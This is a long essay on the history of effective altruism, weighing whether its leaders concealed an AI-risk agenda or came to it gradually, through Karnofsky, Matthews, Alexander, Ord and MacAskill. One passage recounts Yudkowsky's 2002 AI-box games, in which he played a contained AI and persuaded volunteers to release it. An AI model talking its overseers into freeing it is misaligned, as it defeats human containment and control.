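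Later guidance for organisers suggests that leaders came to see the public's impression of the movement as a problem. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism complained that mass media had reduced the movement to earning money and giving it to GiveWell's charities, and recommended explaining the ideas to fewer people in more depth. Gleiberman interprets this as a switch to recruiting people already inclined towards AI. That is possible, but the change would also make sense for people tired of being misunderstood. A 2019 guide for local groups warned that mentioning only one or two uncontroversial causes "might be misleading" and advised naming a wide range. Techdirt treats the guide as image management, but the guide told organisers to disclose what the concealment view says leaders wanted hidden, and so conceded that some newcomers had not been hearing about it.

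### The shell game

A related accusation is that effective altruists retreat from a bold claim to a safe one when challenged, which Gleiberman calls a "motte-and-bailey". The bold claim is that AI and the far future matter most, and the safe one is that people should do good and help others. Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022) makes a similar complaint about longtermism. It quotes a proponent who preferred to define it publicly as the view that the long-run future is one important priority, partly because the public would find this more attractive than a stronger version. The definition is not a lie, since anyone who holds the stronger version also believes the weaker one, but it leads listeners to underestimate how strong that person's view is.

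The essayist Freddie deBoer made a different version of the charge in late 2023, after a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried. In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, he argues that people promote effective altruism as simply doing charity well, which no one could oppose, but that the specifics turn out to be termite sentience, interstellar colonisation and apocalyptic AI. He thinks that everything good about the movement is also available elsewhere and that the distinctive parts are all bad. He would keep the malaria prevention and drop the philosophy. His complaint is mainly that the label adds nothing, whereas Gleiberman's is that leaders use it as cover.

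Scott Alexander, the blogger who in 2015 had advised being quiet about AI, replied within weeks in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*. He argues that the shared aim is not empty, since most people who endorse it don't act on it. He describes an effective altruist as someone who gives a fixed share of income or takes a charitable job, thinks hard about which causes matter most, preferably with some arithmetic, and then follows through. He guesses that fewer than one person in ten makes that commitment of money or work, and that fewer than one in ten of those thinks hard about causes. In his account, the community helps people keep such resolutions, much as Alcoholics Anonymous helps people who already want to stop drinking. He also points out that if you remove everything in a movement that everyone agrees with, only the controversial parts are left.

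That is a good answer to deBoer's claim that there is nothing there. Alexander also explains why nets and AI belong together. He says that anyone who does the arithmetic seriously will, under many assumptions, feel drawn to existential risk, and he describes people who believe in the AI cause agonising over a spreadsheet and then giving to both. But none of this helps a recruit who heard only about the nets.

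The day before, Alexander had published a general defence of the movement, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, which credited it with saving hundreds of thousands of lives. When Pablo (2023) linked the essay on the movement's forum, the commenter elifland (2023) found it not fully candid as a group argument. Citing surveys, elifland thought that most leaders and highly engaged members probably ranked long-term causes first, and noted that longtermists were sharing the essay widely without mentioning that they judged the movement on other grounds. This omission is closer to the retreat that Gleiberman describes than anything in deBoer's essay. The lives saved were real, but they were not the main reason to support the movement for someone who thinks small changes in extinction risk outweigh almost everything else.

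### Why the movement can't have both turned to AI and hidden it all along

Critics often say that effective altruism betrayed the poor and also that it was a front from the beginning. DeBoer comes close to saying both in a single essay, which laments a "turn" to longtermism and calls the movement a Trojan horse, though for utilitarianism rather than AI. Taken in full, the two accusations can't both be true. If the founders used poverty to attract recruits to an AI agenda from the start, the later spending on AI carried out their purpose and betrayed only what the recruits had understood it to be. If they founded the movement to fight poverty and later changed their minds, they had no AI agenda to hide when they began. Gleiberman and Techdirt both recognize this and reject the story that the movement drifted from its mission.

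Weaker versions of this view can be combined. GiveWell's founders may have cared first about proven charity while some of the philosophers in Oxford already thought extinction mattered more. Or leaders may have come round to AI one at a time and kept giving the old talks for some years because they worked. The second possibility fits the documents from 2011 to 2018 rather well, including Kulveit's discovery in 2016 that the conference and the brochures didn't match. If it is right, some leaders were slow to tell the public what they had come to believe, which is a real fault but a smaller one than planning a deception. Judging any particular leader requires knowing when that person began to put AI first. Someone who did so in 2008 and spent 2010 recruiting people by talking about bed nets has much more to explain than someone who did so in 2014.

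## The view that the concern was always open and grew with the evidence

Holden Karnofsky left an unusually full public record of how he came to put AI first. In 2012, while running GiveWell, he advised donors against supporting the Singularity Institute, the charity that later became MIRI. By 2016 he was making AI risk a major priority at the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving. He has since moved to Anthropic. The continuity view relies on cases like his. If his account is accurate, he had no AI agenda to hide in GiveWell's early years, and he wrote openly about the subject both when he doubted the case and when he accepted it.

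### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he started GiveWell, from people who would later become effective altruists. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the institute was a good place to give, but said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

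Donors kept asking Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 he answered them at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute thought that within 20 to 100 years someone might build a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It thought such a machine would probably pursue a formally specified goal, and that humans would be unable to stop it. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance a "Friendly" goal, one compatible with what people want. Karnofsky made three main objections.

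- Switching on an all-powerful "Friendly" machine would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because the builders would be betting everything on a theory that nobody had tested.
- The institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool: it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the best-scoring action itself. Karnofsky thought that very advanced AI could work like Google Maps and would be much safer that way.
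- The institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought it more likely that specialised tools would change the world first, and put the chance that the idea of "Friendliness" would end up irrelevant at over 90%.

He also doubted the institute itself. It had few impressive endorsements, set itself no clear tests, and seemed to believe without good evidence that its people were unusually rational. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing.

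Karnofsky recommended that donors not give to the institute, and he thought withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. People determined to support the cause could put donations into a fund set aside for existential risk and wait for better organisations. He still called preventing global catastrophes a promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it.

He posted all this only on LessWrong because he thought everyone interested would see it there. Anyone could read it, but it mostly reached people who already knew the subject, and a donor who followed only GiveWell's blog would have missed it.

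### What changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his shift at length in September 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The biggest change was in how he interpreted experts' silence on AI risk. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the risk because they had strong arguments against it, and he suspected that the tool-agent distinction was one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people in the field and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested, or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

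Karnofsky's position was still unclear in January 2014, when Eliezer Yudkowsky told him that he had missed any long public statement Karnofsky had made of his views on existential risk. Karnofsky replied that the right thing to be interested in was global catastrophic risk, a broader category, according to the transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*).

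Then Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, since its arguments closely resembled MIRI's. Instead it got much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that matching the goals of AI systems to human values was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no researcher using his tool-agent argument. By early 2015, reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico had convinced him that the experts had no strong counterarguments they hadn't yet stated.

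He had also been learning about the technology. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which fits very complex models to data, made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. Both developments weakened the second of his 2012 objections.

Most of this evidence was about how experts reacted, and only the last part was about AI itself. It was reasonable for him to give weight to the experts' reactions, because his earlier doubts had rested largely on what he thought they believed. But learning that experts have no good reply to an argument removes a reason to reject it, and does much less to show that the argument is right.

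The technology had a larger part in the posts of May 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He cited several advances:

- In a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human.
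- Errors in transcribing a standard set of recorded speech fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015.
- A single system learned to play many Atari games about as well as people, without separate tuning for each game.
- In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, in four games out of five.

He also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. But he thought the answers were mostly off the cuff, and relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI and asking how many breakthroughs each would take. All three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism.

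Karnofsky announced the new priority in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He committed more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause that year and promised a formal review after about a year. He and his colleagues had sought out likely critics, requesting 35 conversations with AI researchers outside their circle and getting 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, although a few prominent researchers they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk.

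### Matthews at Google and the "big tent"

The journalist Dylan Matthews had written admiringly about people who took high-paying jobs to donate to health charities. In the summer of 2015 he went to the movement's conference at Google's campus in Mountain View and was surprised by how much of the talk was about AI. In his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he praised GiveWell and the movement's work on factory farming, but complained that computer science majors had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

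Matthews's main target was an argument from enormous numbers. Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity spread through space and learned to run human minds on computers. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) quotes Matthews as saying that a common response at the conference was that even an infinitesimal reduction in AI risk would therefore do more good than any work on poverty. Matthews objected that this logic could defend just about anything, because nobody could tell whether giving $1,000 to MIRI would lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by so much less that the expected gain was a tiny fraction of one life.

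Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that Matthews's second number, which he read as 10⁻⁶⁶, was absurd. He imagined that a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI is lifted into the air by a tornado, hit by a meteorite, and dropped on a building that terrorists then blow up, while a newspaper reports a tied election between Trump and Sanders and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander roughly estimated the chance of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than the number Matthews treated as plausible. The comparison refutes 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't show whether a $1,000 donation would reduce the risk at all, or might even increase it.

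Alexander said that people worried about AI neither depended on tiny probabilities nor appealed to them often. MIRI also called it a common misconception that the movement's causes divide into probable crises for the poor and improbable global catastrophes. Karnofsky had come to agree about MIRI's staff, finding that they generally offered positive arguments for fairly high probabilities, sometimes meaning at least 1% and sometimes at least 10%.

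The continuity view requires that people would have dropped the cause if the evidence had been poor. But once someone counts 10⁵² future lives, nothing they learn about AI can change its ranking much. The attendees who gave Matthews the infinitesimal argument were reasoning in this second way, though the leaders may not have been.

Other replies were more concerned with keeping the movement together. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism described effective altruism as a "big tent". They said people focused on AI were a minority and agreed that nobody could defend calling global poverty a rounding error. They added that, just before the AI panel, the audience had heard from a Google director who oversaw $100 million a year in giving to education, development and renewable energy. Earthbound Report (2015) pointed out that the Google event was one of three that year, and that the one in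 Melbourne had a whole session on parasitic worms. Jeff Kaufman's *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (jefftk, 2015) described how a newcomer might see "death-by-evil-robots" taking money that could have bought bed nets and conclude that effective altruists were practically burning money.

Effective altruism is still a broad movement, but its priorities have shifted. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in the report on eNCA, that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that it would be false to equate the movement with it.

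### Changing causes as the method

The big-tent reply rests on the argument that effective altruism has a fixed aim, to do as much good as possible, and that people should expect their views on how to achieve it to change as they learn. On this view, bed nets, cage-free hens and AI safety are all ways of pursuing that aim, so effort can shift from nets to AI without changing the movement's purpose. The staff who replied to Matthews said that the movement had always meant following the search for ways to do the most good to places its members had not expected to go.

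Alexander made the point with a calculation from 80,000 Hours. By its estimate, each year an average doctor's work saves the equivalent of 4 years of healthy life. If the same doctor gave away a tenth of a $150,000 salary, the donation could save about 300 years. The result is surprising because most people think of medicine as an obviously altruistic career, but the donation would do more good even if the estimate for the doctor's work were fifty times too low. Alexander saw it as a founding belief of the movement that "when math tells you something weird, you at least consider trusting the math". He thought people who stopped following such arguments at different points still belonged in the same movement. He admitted that less than a third of his own donations went to existential risk and that he couldn't justify the limit.

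The argument is a fairly good answer to the charge of betrayal, except where recruiters had said that poverty was the point. But the doctor example makes the case for AI look stronger than it is. The conclusion about doctors would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of fifty, whereas for anyone counting only people now alive, whether AI work ranks above nets depends on a guess about how much a grant reduces the risk. An aim as broad as doing the most good is also compatible with any change of cause, including one driven by fashion or a rich donor's tastes. So the argument shows that changing causes *can* be faithful to the movement's purpose, but whether this change followed the evidence is a historical question.

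### Matthews changes his mind

In April 2026, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. When he went to the conference at Google, OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Several little-known people he met there later shaped the field. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude.

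Matthews made the same mistake Karnofsky described in 2016. He assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it.

Matthews also cites more recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from the movement's wider circle, made predictions about AI in 2025 that he calls very accurate, except that they mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote, the total was on course to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

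Matthews discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving, one of the institutions whose judgement he praises. But his facts are easy to check, and the admission is embarrassing enough to be credible.

Before the conference, Matthews had mentioned worries about AI in a profile of Open Philanthropy, yet he says he still thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". So a journalist covering the movement could come across the concern without realising how much it mattered to members. That fits a concern that was open but not prominent, and gives some support to both the continuity view and the complaint that the public was hearing about something else. Journalists could report what people said at the 2015 conference, but the organisers made the rule stricter for later events because of what Matthews had done.

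### Whether the movement would have moved back

People who follow evidence should be able to say what would have changed their conclusion, and Karnofsky did so in 2016. He wrote that he could have put the chance of transformative AI well below 10% if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, or had given lower odds themselves. Much later dates in expert surveys would also have affected his view, and so would calculations showing that computers were still decades from matching the brain's processing power. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

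These were real tests, but failing them would have had limited consequences. Karnofsky wrote that even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were negligible, he would have kept the cause as a focus area but given it a lower priority. Two of the tests also depended on the judgement of friends, and he acknowledged that he might be in an "echo chamber" in which advisers and effective altruists reinforced each other's views.

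Having been wrong once, he also changed how he judged ideas. According to the Open Philanthropy account, he would now count a lack of expert endorsement less heavily against an argument and give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant effective altruists. Both changes make sense as lessons from this case, but they also make it easier for the next idea popular within the movement to win support despite the indifference of outsiders.

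The best evidence that his view could move in either direction is that for several years he did not move towards AI. He knew the arguments from 2007, had friends who believed them, and still told donors to keep their money. The movement as a whole never had to show whether its concern would fall if AI progress stalled, because AI kept improving. If progress had stalled after 2016, Coefficient Giving would probably have scaled back its work on AI, but people who reasoned from 10⁵² future lives would have had little reason to stop.

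### Converts and people who already believed

Karnofsky's change of mind had an outsized effect because his organisation deliberately gave great weight to the views of individual leaders. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his shift from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in the organisation's decision to work on AI and support effective altruist organisations.

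The people who first told Karnofsky about AI risk in 2007 already believed in it. He recalls that altruism did not seem to be a central focus of their community then and became one only later. So some of the growth came from two groups merging, one of which was already concerned about AI. By 2016 his staff included people from that group. Nick Beckstead, who was also his housemate, came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Daniel Dewey had worked there and been a research associate at MIRI. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part, but people are poorly placed to judge this about themselves.

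Others also shifted toward AI safety. Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who later founded the AI safety group Redwood Research, had not yet turned to it full time when Matthews met them. A former Giving What We Can researcher, commenting under *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalled opposing 80,000 Hours' explicit focus on longtermism and worrying about its later move further into AI, but now thinks much of that opposition was a mistake.

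Stories like these don't show how common conversion was. Members who considered the same arguments and rejected them were more likely to leave, so those who stayed to describe changing their minds had mostly moved towards AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a useful comparison because his views didn't depend on the movement's conferences. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says that he "updated, hard" once he saw the results of generative AI around the time of the pandemic, and then took a temporary post at OpenAI to work on safety. His example shows that AI's progress could persuade a sceptic by itself, though the results that persuaded him came years after Karnofsky had changed course.

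### Right about progress and right about danger

The mistake Matthews admits is dismissing the possibility that AI would prove hugely important. He doesn't claim that everyone he met in 2015 was right about its dangers, and they disagreed about those dangers then and still do. The forecasts he cites are about what AI would be able to do, what companies would earn and how much they would invest, not about catastrophe.

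The chance that AI causes extinction by some date is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose a sceptic in 2015 put the first at 10% and the second at 5%, for a total of 0.5%. If progress in AI raises the first figure to 90%, the total rises to 4.5%, nine times as high, even though the sceptic has learned nothing new about the second. Another sceptic who put the second at 0.1% would also see a ninefold rise, but only to 0.09%. Progress in AI should make both of them more worried, but they would still disagree about how likely powerful AI is to kill everyone.

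When Karnofsky made AI a priority, he expected its effects to be good on the whole. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", partly because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes justified the work anyway. He did not predict doom, so it would be wrong to treat the arrival of powerful AI as confirming such a prediction.

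People who saw early how fast AI might improve had probably thought about it more carefully than those who dismissed it, so their views on extinction risk deserve some trust. That trust should be limited, because forecasters get regular feedback on investment and test scores but have had none on extinction.

Foresight about AI's progress could also have made the danger worse. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj compares effective altruists to virologists who rightly feared dangerous viruses and may have caused a pandemic by trying to understand them. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent a method of training AI on human feedback. They intended it as a safety technique, but it proved essential to making language models into useful products. People close to the movement were also among the first to work out that models improve predictably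 with size, which made huge investments in them less risky. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway. If it wouldn't have, Matthews was right to admire the foresight of the people he met at Google, and his fear that AI would be a wrong turn for the movement may have been justified for a reason he didn't foresee.

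## What founders and early members wrote about AI, 2000 to 2013

Most interviews and essays about how effective altruism began date from after its interest in AI had become controversial. Earlier posts, papers and dissertations are better evidence of when each founder started to worry about AI, and how much. The earliest came from people who wanted to build AI.

### From building AI to fearing it

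The idea that machines might escape human control is decades older than effective altruism. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. On 27 July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The "singularity" was the point at which machines would overtake human intelligence. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute stated on its tax forms until 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

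The charity that later became MIRI set out to build advanced AI and only gradually turned to warning about it. Safety was part of the plan, as the title of Yudkowsky's June 2001 document "Creating Friendly AI" shows. In 2002 he twice played an AI shut inside a computer, and each time he persuaded a volunteer to release it. The games show that he was already thinking about whether people could contain a clever machine, though they prove little about real ones. In 2007 the charity changed its stated mission, as its emphasis moved from creating a friendly AI to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one.

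Yudkowsky's readers were mainly transhumanists and programmers, but the institute also needed donors. Gleiberman cites appeals from 2002, five years before GiveWell opened, in which the institute and other transhumanists presented their goals as the best use of charitable money, measured by lives saved or improved per dollar. Nothing suggests that GiveWell's founders had read these appeals, but the institute was already making the kind of argument for AI work that is now associated with bed nets.

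Nick Bostrom wrote about the subject for academics. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" listed a badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids. His 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" focused on AI and introduced the thought experiment of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine turns the Earth, and then as much of space as it can reach, into paperclip factories, leaving no room for people even though it bears them no malice. "Astronomical Waste", with its estimate of the lives lost to delay, also appeared in 2003. According to the EA Forum's history, that paper influenced many effective altruists who now work on catastrophic risks.

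Bostrom did not recommend where to donate in any of his three papers. According to Gleiberman, Jason Matheny, who knew the methods of public health, was already presenting the reduction of existential risk in 2006 as the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations. Matheny's paper "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" was published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007. In it, he calculated the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defence as his example, not that of work on AI.

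Matheny also influenced the movement's work on poverty. Toby Ord credits Matheny with introducing him to the health measures that made it possible to compare charities, and Ord built Giving What We Can on such comparisons. If Matheny was recommending both health statistics and work on extinction, the two interests look more like results of asking how much good a dollar can do than like one covering for the other.

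### Felicifia and LessWrong

Many people who later built effective altruism first met on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Seth Baum opened it as a group blog around the end of 2006, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper replaced it with a new version in 2008. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Felicifia*, lists Ord, Carl Shulman and Brian Tomasik among the contributors. Contributors discussed taking a well-paid job to donate, the suffering of wild animals, and whether to give now or later, which all became standard topics in the movement.

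Shulman wrote the plainest early statement about AI there in 2007. He had been the volunteer in a third game with Yudkowsky in 2005, and had also let the AI out. After years of studying existential risks, he had concluded that the largest came from an AI with badly specified goals. He was arranging his life around this, learning about the relevant technology and trying to raise his earnings so that he could spend most of a large income on the problem. He argued that the stakes were many orders of magnitude greater than in good conventional causes such as vaccine research, and that disaster was much likelier than an asteroid strike. He thought even utilitarians who doubted that AI was practical in the coming decades should therefore study it, and he recommended starting with two articles by Yudkowsky.

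Matheny replied that he was inclined to agree but wanted something more rigorous, because Yudkowsky's writing was too informal to impress the people he forwarded it to. Shulman directed him to Bostrom. This public exchange took place in the year GiveWell began. It included nearly all of the later case for AI safety, including the plan to earn money for the cause, an approach the public came to associate with health charities.

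Other members of the forum, Felicifia, were less sure. Its users shared a moral theory, but it led them to several different causes. One, who was leaning towards donating to the Singularity Institute, agreed that friendly AI might be unachievable but thought the vast consequences of success outweighed the poor odds. The same person worried that a friendly AI might spread wild animals, and their suffering, through the universe. Another included killer machines in a list of possible wars but was more concerned about climate change and competition for scarce resources.

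In a participant's account, Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, describes the movement as the merger, between 2008 and 2012, of four overlapping communities:

- the Singularity Institute and LessWrong
- GiveWell and the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up
- Felicifia
- Ord and William MacAskill's organisations in Oxford

Another veteran of Felicifia accepted the list of four founding communities but thought Anthis gave the forum too much weight, because the Oxford group had built most of the movement's institutions. One of the four had existed since 2000 to work on AI, so it would be wrong to say that effective altruists as a whole discovered the subject later.

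Anthis includes Ord and MacAskill among the people active on Felicifia, but using the forum is weak evidence of sharing any particular view found there. The archive of the 2008 version shows only eight posts by Ord. In one, *My Doctoral Thesis* (2009), posted two months before he launched Giving What We Can, he shared his dissertation with members who had asked for it. The dissertation's abstract is about judging decisions, motives and character by their consequences, and doesn't mention extinction or AI.

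LessWrong grew out of essays that Yudkowsky had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson in November 2006. LessWrong's users and the charity evaluators did not know each other well at first. In early 2009 Yudkowsky's colleague Anna Salamon was still explaining to him what GiveWell was. By December 2010 a LessWrong user, Roko Mijic, was running a contest for the best explanation of what people there called efficient charity. Scott Alexander won. In *When Did EA Start?*, Jeff Kaufman counts the contest as an early sign of a movement, because people were working together to put shared ideas into a form that would spread.

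People also came to LessWrong from GiveWell. *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* is by a GiveWell follower who had found the rationalist blogs unappealing in 2008. In early 2010 Tomasik recommended some of Alexander's posts on utilitarianism, and the follower began reading LessWrong and met Nick Beckstead through it. The site became one of the main ways people discovered effective altruism. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, the 813 respondents who considered themselves members had most often first heard of the movement from LessWrong, friends or Giving What We Can, though a voluntary survey could easily overcount keen users of internet forums. Recruits who came through Giving What We Can might have heard nothing about AI, a subject that was hard to miss on LessWrong.

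### Ord and the launch of Giving What We Can

Ord knew about existential risk before he founded Giving What We Can. In the acknowledgements to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on the subject, he writes that he and Bostrom both arrived in Oxford in 2003, that Bostrom probably introduced him to the idea on the day they met, and that they have talked about it ever since. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to *Timeline of effective altruism*. Gleiberman found that Ord was a researcher there in 2007, when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped make the group's first logo.

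Gleiberman also points to work that Ord and Bostrom did together from 2004. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because their best-known joint paper, published in 2006, is about enhancing human intelligence. A 2008 paper that Ord wrote with two other colleagues is more relevant. It is about how to assess very unlikely catastrophes, and its main example is the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. By then Ord was clearly thinking about the end of the world in his professional work, though not especially about AI.

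The organisation Ord founded dealt only with poverty. He first proposed it in 2007 on Felicifia, the forum where Shulman made his appeal about AI the same year. Peter Singer recalls in *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* that he got his first inkling of the movement from an email Ord sent him about the new group. Ord wrote that Singer's argument for individual action on poverty had resonated with him. He described the group's aim as helping people to give more effectively and to make donation "a central part of their lives".

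The group was focused on poverty when its first 30 members joined in November 2009, so Kaufman hesitates to count its launch as the start of effective altruism. It also measured its success by how much money it raised for the poor. In a March 2012 review, the group estimated that volunteers had put in time worth $170,000 and had moved $1.7 million to the development charities that it or GiveWell rated highest. After allowing for people who would have given anyway and members who might drop out, it estimated that each dollar's worth of volunteer time had produced $8 in donations and would produce another $130.

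The pledge is evidence against the view that Ord designed the group to raise money for AI. In 2011 it still named only poverty, so a member who gave the promised tenth to the Singularity Institute would have broken it. A founder who wanted donations for AI is unlikely to have ruled them out. Ord might still have hoped to attract people who would later change their minds, as Gleiberman believes the movement's leaders did, but he did not express that hope in any document from these years. The documents do show that he knew the case for working to prevent extinction and chose to build an organisation to fight poverty instead.

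Other early advice on where to give was also about health and poverty. 80,000 Hours' *The best causes* combined the recommendations of GiveWell and Giving What We Can, and admitted that nobody yet knew the best option. GiveWell's *Our top charities for the 2012 giving season* (2012) suggested that donors give 70% of their money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, 20% to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, and 10% to a charity that treats parasitic worms.

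Peter Hurford brought this list to Felicifia in *GiveWell's New Top Charities (And Proposed Split!)*, where he complained that GiveWell had not evaluated any animal charities. The other members argued about whether to split a donation at all or give the whole sum to whichever charity does the most good. Nobody in the thread proposed giving to AI work instead, although Shulman had posted on the same forum five years earlier. These donors evidently took poverty seriously as a cause in its own right.

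### MacAskill's posts and the 34% figure

MacAskill, who published under the name William Crouch until he married, was writing about existential risk on Felicifia by 2010. Gleiberman cites several posts from 2010 and 2012 in which he included it, with approval, among the causes his organisations might help. 80,000 Hours included existential risk in its work from the beginning. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists Shulman, who had told Felicifia that AI was the greatest danger, as the group's director of careers research in early 2012. Whatever the group's own position was, students who came to it for advice were therefore consulting an organisation that employed one of the most committed believers in AI risk.

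MacAskill (2012) reported a survey figure that members still quote in arguments about the movement's history. It appeared in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, an appeal for donations that he published on 15 November as his first post on LessWrong. He wrote that Giving What We Can was for global poverty, while 80,000 Hours was open to any cause that might plausibly have a high impact, such as poverty, animal welfare or existential risk. According to the post, a "preliminary investigation" of 80,000 Hours members from "last May", which must mean May 2012, found that 34% planned to donate to reducing existential risk and 61% to reducing global poverty.

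The investigation covered only 26 people, so the percentages represent about nine members who favoured existential risk and sixteen who favoured poverty. Even if the 26 had been a random sample, the share of all members who favoured existential risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19% to 54%. By November the group was gaining roughly one member a day, or about as many each month as the survey had covered. The respondents were also describing intentions. They were pledging an average of $1 million each over their careers and had mostly not earned it yet.

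The 34% figure shows that existential risk was already an ordinary choice among the first members of 80,000 Hours, but it isn't specific to AI and can't show what the movement as a whole thought in 2012. MacAskill was willing to announce the result in public, though he chose to do so on LessWrong, where readers were especially likely to welcome it. He also had a reason to stress it, because he was asking them for money.

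One reader objected that anyone who thought research on existential risk was the best cause might do better to fund it directly, since most of the money that MacAskill's groups moved went to poverty or animals. MacAskill answered that people who start thinking about effective altruism fairly often come to rank existential risk at or near the top of their causes. He expected a dollar given to 80,000 Hours to produce more than a dollar's worth of value for that cause alone.

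His reply to another worry tells more about his own thinking. Some utilitarians feared that saving poor people's lives did harm overall, because the people saved would eat meat from factory farms. MacAskill had been troubled by this but no longer thought it decisive. He reasoned as follows:

1. Saving a life does the person who survives some amount of good, which he called N.
2. The extra suffering of farm animals might come to −10N. It would stop growing within a few centuries, because he expected cheaper and tastier substitutes to replace factory farming.
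3. Saving a life also speeds up economic and technological progress very slightly. That benefit lasts as long as civilisation does and reaches far more people, so it might come to 1,000N.

The total is 991N, so saving the life is still worthwhile. With these numbers, which MacAskill said were only illustrative, the person protected from malaria receives about a thousandth of the benefit. He took the third step from the first half of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". He added his often-quoted conditional remark about existential risk dwarfing poverty only after this.

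By the end of 2012, MacAskill knew Bostrom's argument well, found at least part of it persuasive, and was using its reasoning to defend bed nets. It is therefore hard to argue that he simply discovered the long-term future later. In *What We Owe the Future*, published in 2022, he wrote that he had tried to make the case for longtermism that would have convinced him "a decade ago". That remark can be consistent with his earlier use of the argument, since a philosopher can use an argument for years before letting it decide what he works on.

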